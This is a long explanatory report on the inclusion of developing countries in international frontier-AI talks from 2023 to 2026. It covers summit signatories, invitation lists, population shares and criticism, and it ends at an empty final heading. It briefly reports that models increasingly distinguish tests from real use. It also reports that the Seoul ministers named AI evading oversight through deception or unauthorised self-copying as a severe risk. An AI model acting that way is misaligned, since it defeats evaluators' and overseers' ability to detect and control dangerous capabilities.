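# The inclusion of developing countries in international talks on frontier AI

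## What are the talks on frontier AI, and which countries count as developing?

Since November 2023, governments have met at a series of international conferences to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States or China, build these models, and people in almost every country use them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that governments requested at the first conference, reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below a tenth.

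Most governments are therefore customers. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes countries that have to adopt systems designed for other places and trained largely on Western data, because computing power, data and expertise are mainly in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and China. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) similarly distinguishes producers of AI from consumers. Producers choose when to release a model, which tests it should pass and what error rate is tolerable, usually before anyone abroad has seen the product. A government whose citizens use the model has little say in these decisions unless its own law applies to the company or other governments include it in the talks.

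At first, developing countries mostly did not take part in talks on frontier AI. Adan pointed out in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, an essay published shortly before the first AI summit, that the early discussions ran through the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, whose members are overwhelmingly rich countries. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, partly broke that pattern and began a series of AI summits to which the host government invites the participants. In 2025 the United Nations opened a second track, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which any member state may attend. Smaller initiatives followed. Norway and Finland launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026, and in November President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered governments and companies to sign a Paris Call on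 AI safety. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the Paris signatories were most concerned with cyberattacks, with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and with loss of human control over AI systems.

### Frontier, compute, evaluation, institute

The working definition of frontier AI comes from *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It covers general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and some narrower systems with harmful capabilities, provided they "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model that was at the frontier in November 2023 is ordinary now. Because the standard rises with the technology, a country can gain access to steadily better AI without getting any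 closer to the frontier.

Companies need specialised chips and data centres, known as compute, to train and run AI models. The cost of compute is a large part of why so few companies reach the frontier. Okolo and Raji cite estimates that training a prominent model costs millions of dollars and could cost a billion by 2027. Almost half the world's data centres are in the United States, while only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access.

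An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do and how it fails. Testers might check whether a model gives a novice real help towards making a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule this out. Interpreting the results takes skill because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and testers can miss a dangerous ability.

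Some governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. Several of these institutes are linked by an international network for the measurement and evaluation of advanced AI. A government without an institute has to rely on what the developer discloses or what another government chooses to share.

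### What a declaration commits a government to

AI summits have usually ended in a declaration, a political statement in which governments endorse shared aims without legal force. The wording of the Bletchley Declaration is typical. The countries "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", undertake to act "as appropriate", and accept that their approaches may differ according to national circumstances and law. The declaration sets no deadlines, provides for no inspections or penalties, and did not need to be ratified by any parliament. New Zealand, which was not represented at the summit, joined the declaration in October 2024.

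A treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually after ratification at home. A state that breaks it violates international law, even if no one can make it comply.

A UN General Assembly resolution is usually a recommendation to member states, but the Assembly can give orders to the UN's own bodies. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reproduces the passage of Resolution 79/325, which set up the Global Dialogue, in which the Assembly "decides" that the Dialogue will meet in Geneva in 2026 and in New York in 2027. The Assembly has no comparable power to require a company to hand over a model for testing.

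A national law can require that within the state's jurisdiction. Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. Lawmakers in Washington or Beijing can regulate frontier developers based in their own countries, which affects users abroad, while lawmakers in Nairobi or Abuja can regulate those developers mainly through the business they do in Kenya or Nigeria. The European Union has few frontier companies but a large market, and it has had more influence than most importers of AI. Okolo and Raji describe how its rules spread to other countries, which scholars call the Brussels Effect.

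Declarations still have consequences. The International AI Safety Report exists because leaders at Bletchley asked for it, and the later summits follow from the declaration made there. But the talks have remained non-binding. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres brought a proposal for a shared framework on AI risk to a special summit in Barbados. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said beforehand that it was neither a treaty nor a regulation, as reported in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

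### Which countries count as developing

Governments call their countries "developing" on several grounds, some of them historical or diplomatic. Income is the easiest to apply consistently. Every July the World Bank sorts economies into four groups by the previous year's gross national income per head, converted into US dollars in a way that smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates. From here on, "developing country" means one in the low, lower-middle or upper-middle group. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) lists the thresholds below, which apply until the end of June 2027.

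| Income group | National income per head, 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | Rwanda |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | Kenya, Nigeria, India |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | Brazil, Indonesia, the Philippines |
| High | More than $14,375 | Chile, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Barbados |

The Philippines moved up a World Bank income group in July 2026, after its economy grew by an average of 5.8% a year for five years. Other moves had less to do with growth. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), Jordan rose because its statisticians found the economy to be nearly 10% larger than they had thought, and Togo mainly because a census cut the estimate of its population by 11.7%. The groups are useful for counting how many developing countries attend the talks, but they are a poor guide to how many engineers or regulators a government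 can call on.

The World Bank places China in the upper-middle-income group, along with Türkiye and Ukraine, so by income China is a developing country. But Chinese companies build frontier models, and Chinese officials attend the talks as representatives of a producer country. Counting China among the developing countries without saying so would therefore mislead readers.

"Global South" is a looser term, a political label for the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia and the Middle East. No institution keeps an official list, and authors define the term differently. Anthony and colleagues use "Global South" for states and institutions and "Global Majority" for people and communities that have historically been exploited or marginalised. Okolo and Raji apply "Global Majority" to countries. Adan named Mexico, Turkey, Colombia and Costa Rica as the OECD members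 usually considered part of the Global South. She left out Chile, although it is also a Latin American OECD member and, like Costa Rica, is now in the World Bank's high-income group.

The Gulf states fit even less well. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates belong, like Chile, to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, and diplomats often count them in the Global South for that reason. Yet they are rich, and the Emirates produces AI as well as buying it. At the Barbados summit, the Emirati delegate presented the country's Falcon family of models, including one for the Emirati dialect, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). The Emirates' inclusion is poor evidence that the talks have opened up to countries like Rwanda, so these three countries should be named separately.

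### Five degrees of inclusion

At a public discussion in Geneva in July 2026, Annalena Baerbock, who was then presiding over the UN General Assembly, faced a question about how countries of the Global South could gain genuine influence on the rules for AI and not just "a performative seat at the table". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that she began by conceding that the UN is only the sum of its 193 member states. The question is fair, and answering it requires separating several things that officials tend to combine under the word "inclusion".

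The most basic form of inclusion is an invitation. At the summits, the host decides who gets one. The French presidency listed the heads of state and government of eight countries at Macron's meeting in November 2026, and only Sierra Leone is a developing country. UN member states don't need a host's invitation to take part in the UN Dialogue.

A government can attend talks without signing the resulting text, or sign without having attended. By the eve of the Barbados summit, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Norwegian and Finnish call, and 17 states and 10 AI developers had endorsed the Paris call. Signing a text that others drafted shows agreement, or at least no strong objection, but it is weak evidence of influence.

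Countries that set the agenda have more influence because they decide what the others discuss. Hosts and chairs have most of this power. India had it at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and El Salvador shared it with Estonia as co-chair of the first Global Dialogue. This matters because priorities differ. In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before that Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Capacity building means helping a country gain the skills, compute, data and institutions to use and oversee AI.

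When people speak of an equal say, they most often mean voting on rules, but this degree of inclusion is largely hypothetical at present because no forum open to all states yet votes on binding rules for frontier models. Each member state has one vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus, and the first Dialogue ended in a summary by its co-chairs. De Mooij (2026) argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* that formally equal terms give the UN its legitimacy but also make it hard for states to agree on more than the lowest common denominator.

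Access to models and test results is the most practical of the five, but signing a declaration does not guarantee it. Leaving aside China, Türkiye and Ukraine, seven developing countries agreed the declaration on the first day at Bletchley: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. On the second day, the UK government (2023) published a statement on governments and companies working together to test the next generation of models. Its backers were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They did not include any of the seven developing countries.

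The Paris Call might narrow that gap a little. Its signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in a public repository, where any government could read them. The repository would leave out the sensitive results, which are likely to include the most worrying findings on weapons and cyberattacks.

A country can have one of these without the others. Barbados, a small high-income island state, helped set the agenda of a safety summit without building frontier models, and Singapore joined the testing statement in 2023 without hosting any talks.

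### The meetings, 2023 to 2027

The table covers both tracks, along with the Paris and Barbados meetings of November 2026. Meetings hosted by the UN alone are part of the Global Dialogue, which began with a launch event in New York. Nearly 170 states attended its first full session, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, 2026). The dates for 2027 come from the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* and NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The United Arab Emirates is due to host the summit after Geneva's, in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

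| Date | Place | Host |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom |
| May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea |
| February 2025 | Paris | France |
| September 2025 | New York | United Nations |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi | India |
| 6–7 July 2026 | Geneva | United Nations |
| November 2026 | Paris | France |
| 23 November 2026 | Bridgetown | Barbados and the United Nations |
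| 3–4 May 2027 | New York | United Nations |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva | Switzerland |

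## Which countries signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, and which were absent?

All the governments that came to Bletchley Park, and no others, agreed to the declaration. The UK government lists 28 countries and, separately, the European Union. Some press reports gave 27 or 29, probably because they left out the host or counted the EU as a country. The table sorts the 28 by region and by the World Bank's income groups for 2026. None of the 28 has moved from middle to high income since 2023.

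| Region | Low- and middle-income | High-income |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | none |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil | Chile |
| Middle East | Türkiye | Israel, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| Rest of Asia | China, India, Indonesia, Philippines | Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
| Europe | Ukraine | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
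| North America | none | Canada, United States |
| Oceania | none | Australia |

Ten of the 28 countries that signed are low- or middle-income, or seven excluding China, Türkiye and Ukraine. Rwanda was the only low-income country at the summit.

### The absent countries

Many large developing countries were absent: Ethiopia, Egypt and South Africa in Africa, Mexico and Argentina in Latin America, and Pakistan, Bangladesh and Vietnam in Asia. About a billion people lived in those eight countries in 2023. No government from Central America, the Caribbean, Central Asia or the Pacific islands took part.

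Attendance followed economic size fairly closely. Of the 19 countries in the G20, the forum of large economies, only Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa were absent. The clearest exception was Rwanda, which attended despite having one of the smaller economies in Africa.

It is rarely possible to tell whether an absent government declined an invitation or never received one. Later in November 2023, a member of parliament asked ministers to publish both the invitation list and the attendance list. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the minister who answered, Saqib Bhatti, linked only to the list of organisations that attended. South Africa is the most puzzling case. In late October, UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) listed the country among those likely to send a delegation, along with Canada, Brazil and India. A week later it was not on the UK government's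 attendance list, and TechCentral, a South African news site, noted that it had not signed the declaration either. South Africa may have declined, or UKTN may have been wrong about the invitation.

### Counting countries and counting people

The summit brought together a small share of the world's countries, but they hold a much larger share of its population. The next table shows both, with approximate 2023 populations in millions. Egypt is listed under Africa and Russia under Europe, and the Middle East runs from Türkiye to Iran and Yemen.

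| Region | Signatories among UN members | People in signatory countries (millions) | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 of 54 (6%) | Nigeria 228 + Kenya 55 + Rwanda 14 = 297 of 1,480 | 20% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 of 33 (6%) | Brazil 211 + Chile 20 = 231 of 660 | 35% |
| Middle East | 4 of 14 (29%) | Türkiye 87 + Saudi Arabia 33 + Emirates 11 + Israel 9 = 140 of 370 | 38% |
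| Rest of Asia | 7 of 33 (21%) | India 1,438 + China 1,423 + Indonesia 281 + Japan 124 + Philippines 115 + South Korea 52 + Singapore 6 = 3,439 of 4,400 | 78% |
| Europe | 9 of 43 (21%) | Germany 85 + UK 69 + France 66 + Italy 59 + Spain 48 + Ukraine 38 + Netherlands 18 + Switzerland 9 + Ireland 5 = 397 of 746 | 53% |
| North America | 2 of 2 (100%) | United States 343 + Canada 39 = 382 of 383 | nearly 100% |
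| Oceania | 1 of 14 (7%) | Australia 26 of 46 | 57% |
| World | 28 of 193 (15%) | 4,912 of 8,090 | 61% |

India and China account for much of the world figure. Excluding them from both totals, the signatories had 2,051 million of the world's 5,229 million people, or 39%. Nigeria had more than three-quarters of the 297 million people in the African signatory countries.

The table also understates Europe's presence because it leaves out the EU's own signature. Six EU members signed individually. The other 21 have about 168 million people, and counting them brings the total to 49 of 193 UN members (25%) and about 63% of the world's people. African governments had no comparable collective representation. The African Union had joined the G20 that September, but it was not among the seven multilateral organisations on the British guest list, which included the Council of Europe and the OECD.

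### New Zealand and Chile

The attendee list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), published on the eve of the summit, named 27 governments that had confirmed they would attend. It did not include Britain, the host. New Zealand was on the list but did not sign the declaration, while Chile signed but was not on the list. Removing New Zealand and adding Chile and Britain gives the 28 signatories.

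The discrepancy dates from the summit's opening day, when the Irish News' *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gave the same total of 27 and named New Zealand among them. Two days later, RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) reported that New Zealand had not signed because nobody represented it there. ITP's *Responsible AI toolkits launched as nations release the Bletchley Declaration on AI* suggested that the country's unfinished change of government might have contributed to its absence, which is plausible but only a guess.

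There is no comparable account for Chile. According to Streetguide's *AI Safety Summit* (2024), ministers told parliament in January 2024 that the published list covered those who had confirmed before the summit, and that a more detailed list would follow. A late acceptance by Chile would be consistent with this. Chile's participation mattered for the region's representation, since Brazil was the only Latin American government on the confirmed list.

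### How Britain chose its guests

The UK government planned a small summit rather than one that would represent all the world's states. In the introduction to *AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials said they would bring together "a small number of countries", along with academics, companies and civil society groups "who have already done thinking in this area". They planned for about 100 participants, to keep the discussion focused. Viscount Camrose, the minister responsible for AI, told UKTN that the size of the venue was a downside but had imposed discipline on attendance and agenda. About 150 people came.

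Security and technological power also influenced who was invited. In a written answer on Parallel Parliament, the government said it had weighed national security in choosing partners and invitees. The Irish News reported that Downing Street defended inviting China by saying that all the world leaders in AI should be there. UKTN, citing Sifted, reported that Britain had invited only six of the EU's 27 members by early September, so small and medium-sized rich countries were also left out.

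None of this explains why Britain invited Rwanda and apparently not Ethiopia, or Kenya and not Egypt. Having "already done thinking" is a loose test that favours governments with an AI strategy or existing ties to British officials. A country with neither would have had little chance to show an interest, especially as formal discussions with other governments began only in September.

Developing countries were even less represented among the other guests. The attendee list includes 46 academic and civil society bodies but doesn't give their nationalities. Judging by headquarters, four are from developing countries: the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI in Beijing, the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an African Union body based in The Gambia. So are three of the 40 companies and industry bodies, Alibaba and Tencent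 from China and Rise Networks from Nigeria. Together these are 7 of the 86 organisations (8%), or 3 if the Chinese ones are not counted. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 20 American organisations among the same 40.

The governments of India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya attended the summit, but the participant list included no company, university or campaign group from any of these countries. A university from Argentina attended, though the country's government did not. Counting organisations by headquarters misses people from developing countries who came for an institution elsewhere, but it gives a fairly good indication of which countries' organisations the hosts thought relevant.

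Developing countries also had little role in running the discussions. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) names the chairs of the eight roundtables on the first day, and only Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was from a developing country. The others came from Britain, Canada, Singapore and institutions based mainly in the United States.

### What the declaration promises developing countries

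The signatories dealt with developing countries directly in only one sentence, where they "welcome development-orientated approaches and policies" that could help these countries build AI capacity, use AI for sustainable growth and narrow the development gap. This expresses approval, but no government committed to paying for chips, training engineers or sharing a model. In the same sentence, they say that international collaboration should "endeavour to engage" a broad range of partners "as appropriate", which lets each government decide who the partners are.

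The declaration's wording is a little firmer elsewhere. The signatories "resolve" to extend their cooperation on frontier risks to more countries, to support an internationally inclusive network of safety research, and to sustain an inclusive global dialogue. They did not say which countries they would include. Early in the text, they list health, education and food security among the public services that AI should benefit, and link this to the UN's development goals.

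The declaration's most useful passage for a country like Kenya may be one that does not mention development, in which the signatories agreed that those who build frontier AI bear "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing. If a company tests a model properly before release, users in Nairobi benefit as well as users in London. But the passage gives Kenyan officials no way to find out whether the company did so.

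Some measures agreed or announced around the declaration were more concrete. One was the request for what became the International AI Safety Report. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), a panel with representatives of the participating countries would advise the report's writers, so attendance brought at least an advisory role in describing the risks. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others also announced AI for Development, an £80 million programme to work with innovators and institutions across Africa. This was the largest practical offer to African countries at the summit, though the donors could have made it without any declaration.

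The third was the testing statement from the second day, which no developing country backed. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participating governments planned to share test results, where they could do so safely, with other countries where a model "will be deployed", which could cover almost any country. They also said they would, "as appropriate", look to support developing country partners in building their own capacity for safety testing. Both clauses offered more to countries that buy AI than the declaration did, but the participating governments could decide when to apply them.

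Commentators soon confused the declaration with the separate statement on testing. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, wrote that Britain had got Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign the commitment on testing before release. He was president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and had chaired one of the summit's roundtables, but the official testing statement includes none of the three countries. Katusiime, in *Africa snubbed at global AI safety summit*, published in the Ugandan magazine *The Independent*, wrongly reported that governments signing the declaration would be able to test leading companies' models. A reader in Lagos or Brasília could easily have concluded from such reports that their government had gained access to frontier models, when it had only agreed that the risks were serious.

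### The objections, and the hosts' reply

Much of the criticism in Britain focused more on class and corporate power than on geography. On the Monday before the summit, more than 100 organisations called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Rishi Sunak, the prime minister. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. As Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reported, the signatories objected that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules while the workers and communities affected had no representation. They wanted attention to harms that already occur, such as dismissal by algorithm and unfair profiling for loans. The letter also had support outside Britain, including from the International Trade Union Confederation, which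 has members in 167 countries and territories.

Some guests agreed. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reported that 11 organisations at the summit released their own letter, arguing that a focus on future dangers neglected discrimination, economic displacement and exploitation. Chinasa Okolo, who attended for the Brookings Institution and later co-wrote *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, objected that the main conversations left out harm to data labellers, who sort and tag the material companies use to train their models.

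Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, linked the summit's guest list to its agenda. He argued that AI depends on labour, water and minerals from many countries, so the people affected have a stake in its rules even if their countries build no models. He had interviewed residents of Cerrillos, a working-class district of Santiago, Chile, who were fighting a planned Google data centre that they expected to use 169 litres of water a second during a severe drought. In Kenya, he noted, some data labellers earned less than $2 an hour and had to look at distressing material. The summit's two themes, misuse of AI and loss of control over it, covered neither case. He contrasted Britain with China, which had just launched an AI governance initiative that encouraged developing countries to take part.

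Lehuedé's Chilean example proved awkward, because Chile signed the declaration that same week. Its government had also just brought 20 Latin American and Caribbean states together at the presidential palace in Santiago to seek a common voice on AI regulation, according to InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Chile's presence weakens his objection to who was invited more than his objection to the themes, because signing did not put water use or labellers' pay on the agenda.

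African commentators differed in tone. Katusiime wrongly wrote that Britain had invited no African leaders or technology firms; Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Rise Networks were on the list. His comparison of priorities is more persuasive. Makerere University's AI laboratory in Kampala was working on malaria diagnosis, advice for small farmers and datasets for East African languages, but lacked the money to take such tools beyond the prototype. *Safety summit paves way for regulation of AI* (Monyae, 2023) welcomed the summit. Monyae, a professor of international relations at the University of Johannesburg, hoped that bringing China and the United States together would reduce the danger of an arms race and perhaps lead to a binding treaty. He added that Africa must be part of the conversation because it would feel the effects too, but did not complain about his own country's absence.

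The following week, ESG Investor's *Inclusivity Key to Minimising AI's Social Harms* called representation of the developing world "noticeably scant". It quoted Tess Buckley, an AI ethics analyst, who doubted that participants could understand AI's harms when nobody suffering them was in the room.

In its account of the consultations before the summit, part of *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government promised "a globally representative group" of leaders, businesses, academics and civil society. The governments that attended arguably fit that description by population, but the small number of African and Latin American countries is hard to reconcile with it. The UK also pointed to 24 consultation events held before the summit. Their stated purpose was to hear the widest range of domestic voices, so they addressed criticism from Britain better than criticism from countries such as Kenya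 or Chile. People elsewhere could put questions to officials on social media.

Sunak defended the agenda by saying that people need not lose sleep over existential risk, but that its consequences would be so serious that governments had to discuss it. That is a reasonable ground for holding one meeting on extreme risks, and a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen would not spare poor countries. The reply was weaker on other harms. Officials thought bias, misinformation and job losses were best handled at home and in existing international processes, such as the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. Adan had already criticised the OECD, the Global Partnership and the G7 for excluding the Global South, so a government left out of Bletchley was likely to be left out of the bodies to which Britain had referred its concerns.

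Summit participants conceded part of the criticism. According to the chair's summary, they wanted governments to tackle existing harms as energetically as frontier risks, and acknowledged that developing countries may lack the technology to build AI but will feel its effects. They left equity for later sessions, along with several stricter safety proposals. In the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), technology secretary Michelle Donelan described the summit as the start of a process that would let every nation share in the benefits. South Korea and France, both rich countries, had agreed to host the next two meetings.

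## Did participation widen at the summits after Bletchley?

Participation widened at the third and fourth AI summits, but not at the second. The governments that signed in Seoul, in May 2024, came from the same small group that Britain had invited to Bletchley. The number of countries signing then doubled in Paris and rose by more than half in New Delhi, in February 2026, at the first summit hosted by a developing country. The table counts only countries, so it excludes the EU, which joined all five texts. The income groups are the World Bank's for 2026.

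| Text | Countries | Low- and middle-income | The same, without China, Türkiye and Ukraine | African | Latin American and Caribbean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | 10 (36%) | 7 (25%) | 3 | 2 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | 9 (33%) | 7 (26%) | 3 | 2 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | 18 (31%) | 16 (28%) | 7 | 4 |
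| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 90 | 41 (46%) | 39 (43%) | 12 | 13 |

India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda have signed at every summit. Of the eight large developing countries missing at Bletchley, Mexico first signed in Seoul, South Africa in Paris, and Bangladesh, Egypt and Ethiopia in New Delhi. Argentina, Pakistan and Vietnam have signed none of the texts.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together, partly online. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) contains the text and lists the signatories, which were the same governments that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. They promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in talks on AI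 governance, though all of them were rich.

Ministers agreed a second text the next day. It was signed by 27 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Mexico, India, Indonesia and the Philippines, but not Brazil or China. China was not invited to the leaders' session but sent an official to the ministers' session, according to The Korea Times (2024). Landi (2024) reported in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* that China took part in the talks but did not sign. Brazil is not listed even as a participant, and no stated reason for its absence has come to light in English or Portuguese.

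Several of the countries that signed the ministers' text at Seoul seem not to have attended. The participant list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes 20 governments, and Rwanda is the only African one. Kenya, Nigeria, Mexico and Indonesia signed but are not on the list, and neither are four richer signatories. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives an almost identical list of main participants. So of the three African governments that signed, probably only Rwanda's had a minister or official present.

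Mexico was probably invited to Bletchley, although it looks like a new arrival at Seoul. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Seoul organisers as following Britain's invitation list. That list can be inferred from the *International AI Safety Report*, a UK government notice on a related expert panel whose members came from "the 30 nations that were invited" to Bletchley. The 30 are the Bletchley signatories plus Mexico and New Zealand. Every country that signed in Seoul was among the 30, and only Brazil, China and Ireland from that group did not sign there. South Africa is not among the 30, which suggests that Britain never invited it and that the press report naming it as a likely guest was wrong.

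The ministers' text is more specific about frontier risk than any other summit statement a developing country has signed. The signatories recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

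Most of the practical duties fell on governments of countries with frontier developers. The signatories recognised their growing role in promoting outside evaluations of models "developed in our jurisdictions", but Kenya and Nigeria had no frontier models to evaluate. The two countries did gain a claim to help set the threshold for danger. In the section on inclusivity, the ministers encouraged developing countries to participate in discussions on the UN's development goals and "global common interests". The section on safety has no such invitation, only a recognition that testing methods should take account of different cultures and languages.

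Companies made firmer promises at the Seoul summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that 16 firms signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which they would set risk thresholds and not develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

### Paris, February 2025

France invited far more people to the Paris summit. Participants came from over 100 countries, and 58 countries signed the final statement, according to the text and signatory list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The EU and the African Union Commission also signed, giving Africa a collective signature for the first time. Brazil and China returned as signatories, Kenya and Nigeria signed again, and South Africa, Senegal, Morocco and Djibouti signed for the first time. The Philippines and Türkiye, which had signed in Seoul, did not sign in Paris.

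The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the declaration from the 2025 Paris summit. This was a serious loss for developing countries, because the text with the widest African support so far lacked the government with the most power over frontier developers and the one that had started the summits and built the first AI safety institute. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, describe the summit as overshadowed by President Donald Trump's first months back in office and by Washington's enthusiasm for deregulation.

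The signatories gave more space to developing countries than the Seoul signatories had. They stressed the urgency of helping these countries build AI capacity, and some of them launched a platform for "public interest AI", meant to offer technical assistance with data, audits, compute, talent and financing. *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, by the Cape Town policy institute Research ICT Africa, puts the investment in a related initiative, Current AI, at $400 million. That sum is substantial but small compared with the cost of frontier models, and the statement sets no share aside for poor countries.

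The Paris summit also covered some of the issues that critics had found missing at Bletchley. Participants discussed AI's energy use for the first time at a summit and agreed on a network of observatories to track AI's effects on jobs. Kenya, India, Morocco and Chile were among 11 governments in a new Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI.

The Paris statement barely addressed frontier risk and did not use the word "frontier". The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing one risk, AI's effect on the integrity of information. The statement did not include the proposals on thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue and a scientific panel through the UN. This was close to what Brazil wanted. According to O Mundo Diplomático,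 its foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, told a panel in Paris that international governance of AI needed an inclusive process with adequate representation of developing countries.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit drew governments from more than 100 countries. By 21 February, 88 countries and organisations had endorsed its declaration, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran. Kenya and Brazil also endorsed the declaration, but Nigeria and South Africa did not.

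Some published figures overstate the change. Research ICT Africa gives the Global South's share of the signatories as 75% and the Global North's as 35%, which add up to 110%. Just under half of the signatory countries are low- or middle-income, which is still the largest share at any summit. Latin America and the Caribbean gained the most signatories, going from 4 in Paris to 13.

The declaration contains nothing on frontier risk, and the words "frontier", "risk" and "safety" do not occur in it. The closest section is "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy that enables innovation. They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can adapt. The commons could be useful to a regulator in a country without an AI safety institute,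 if someone maintains it.

The rest concerns access to AI, skills, science, energy use and economic growth. The signatories "take note of" a charter on spreading AI resources more widely, a library of successful uses and a set of principles for retraining workers. Taking note of a document is weaker than endorsing it. All three initiatives are voluntary, and the signatories set no deadlines and committed no money to them. They also wrote of "all countries" and never used the phrase "developing countries", which is odd for a summit in India. Research ICT Africa judged the commitments minimal and regretted that the middle powers did not form a new coalition, as some governments had done in Paris.

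India achieved more outside the declaration. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure chip supplies whose members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. According to Research ICT Africa, the summit drew more than $200 billion in investment pledges. The Indian government also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary undertakings that global and Indian companies endorsed. Frontier AI was therefore still a subject in New Delhi, but only companies made commitments on it.

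### Complaints about New Delhi

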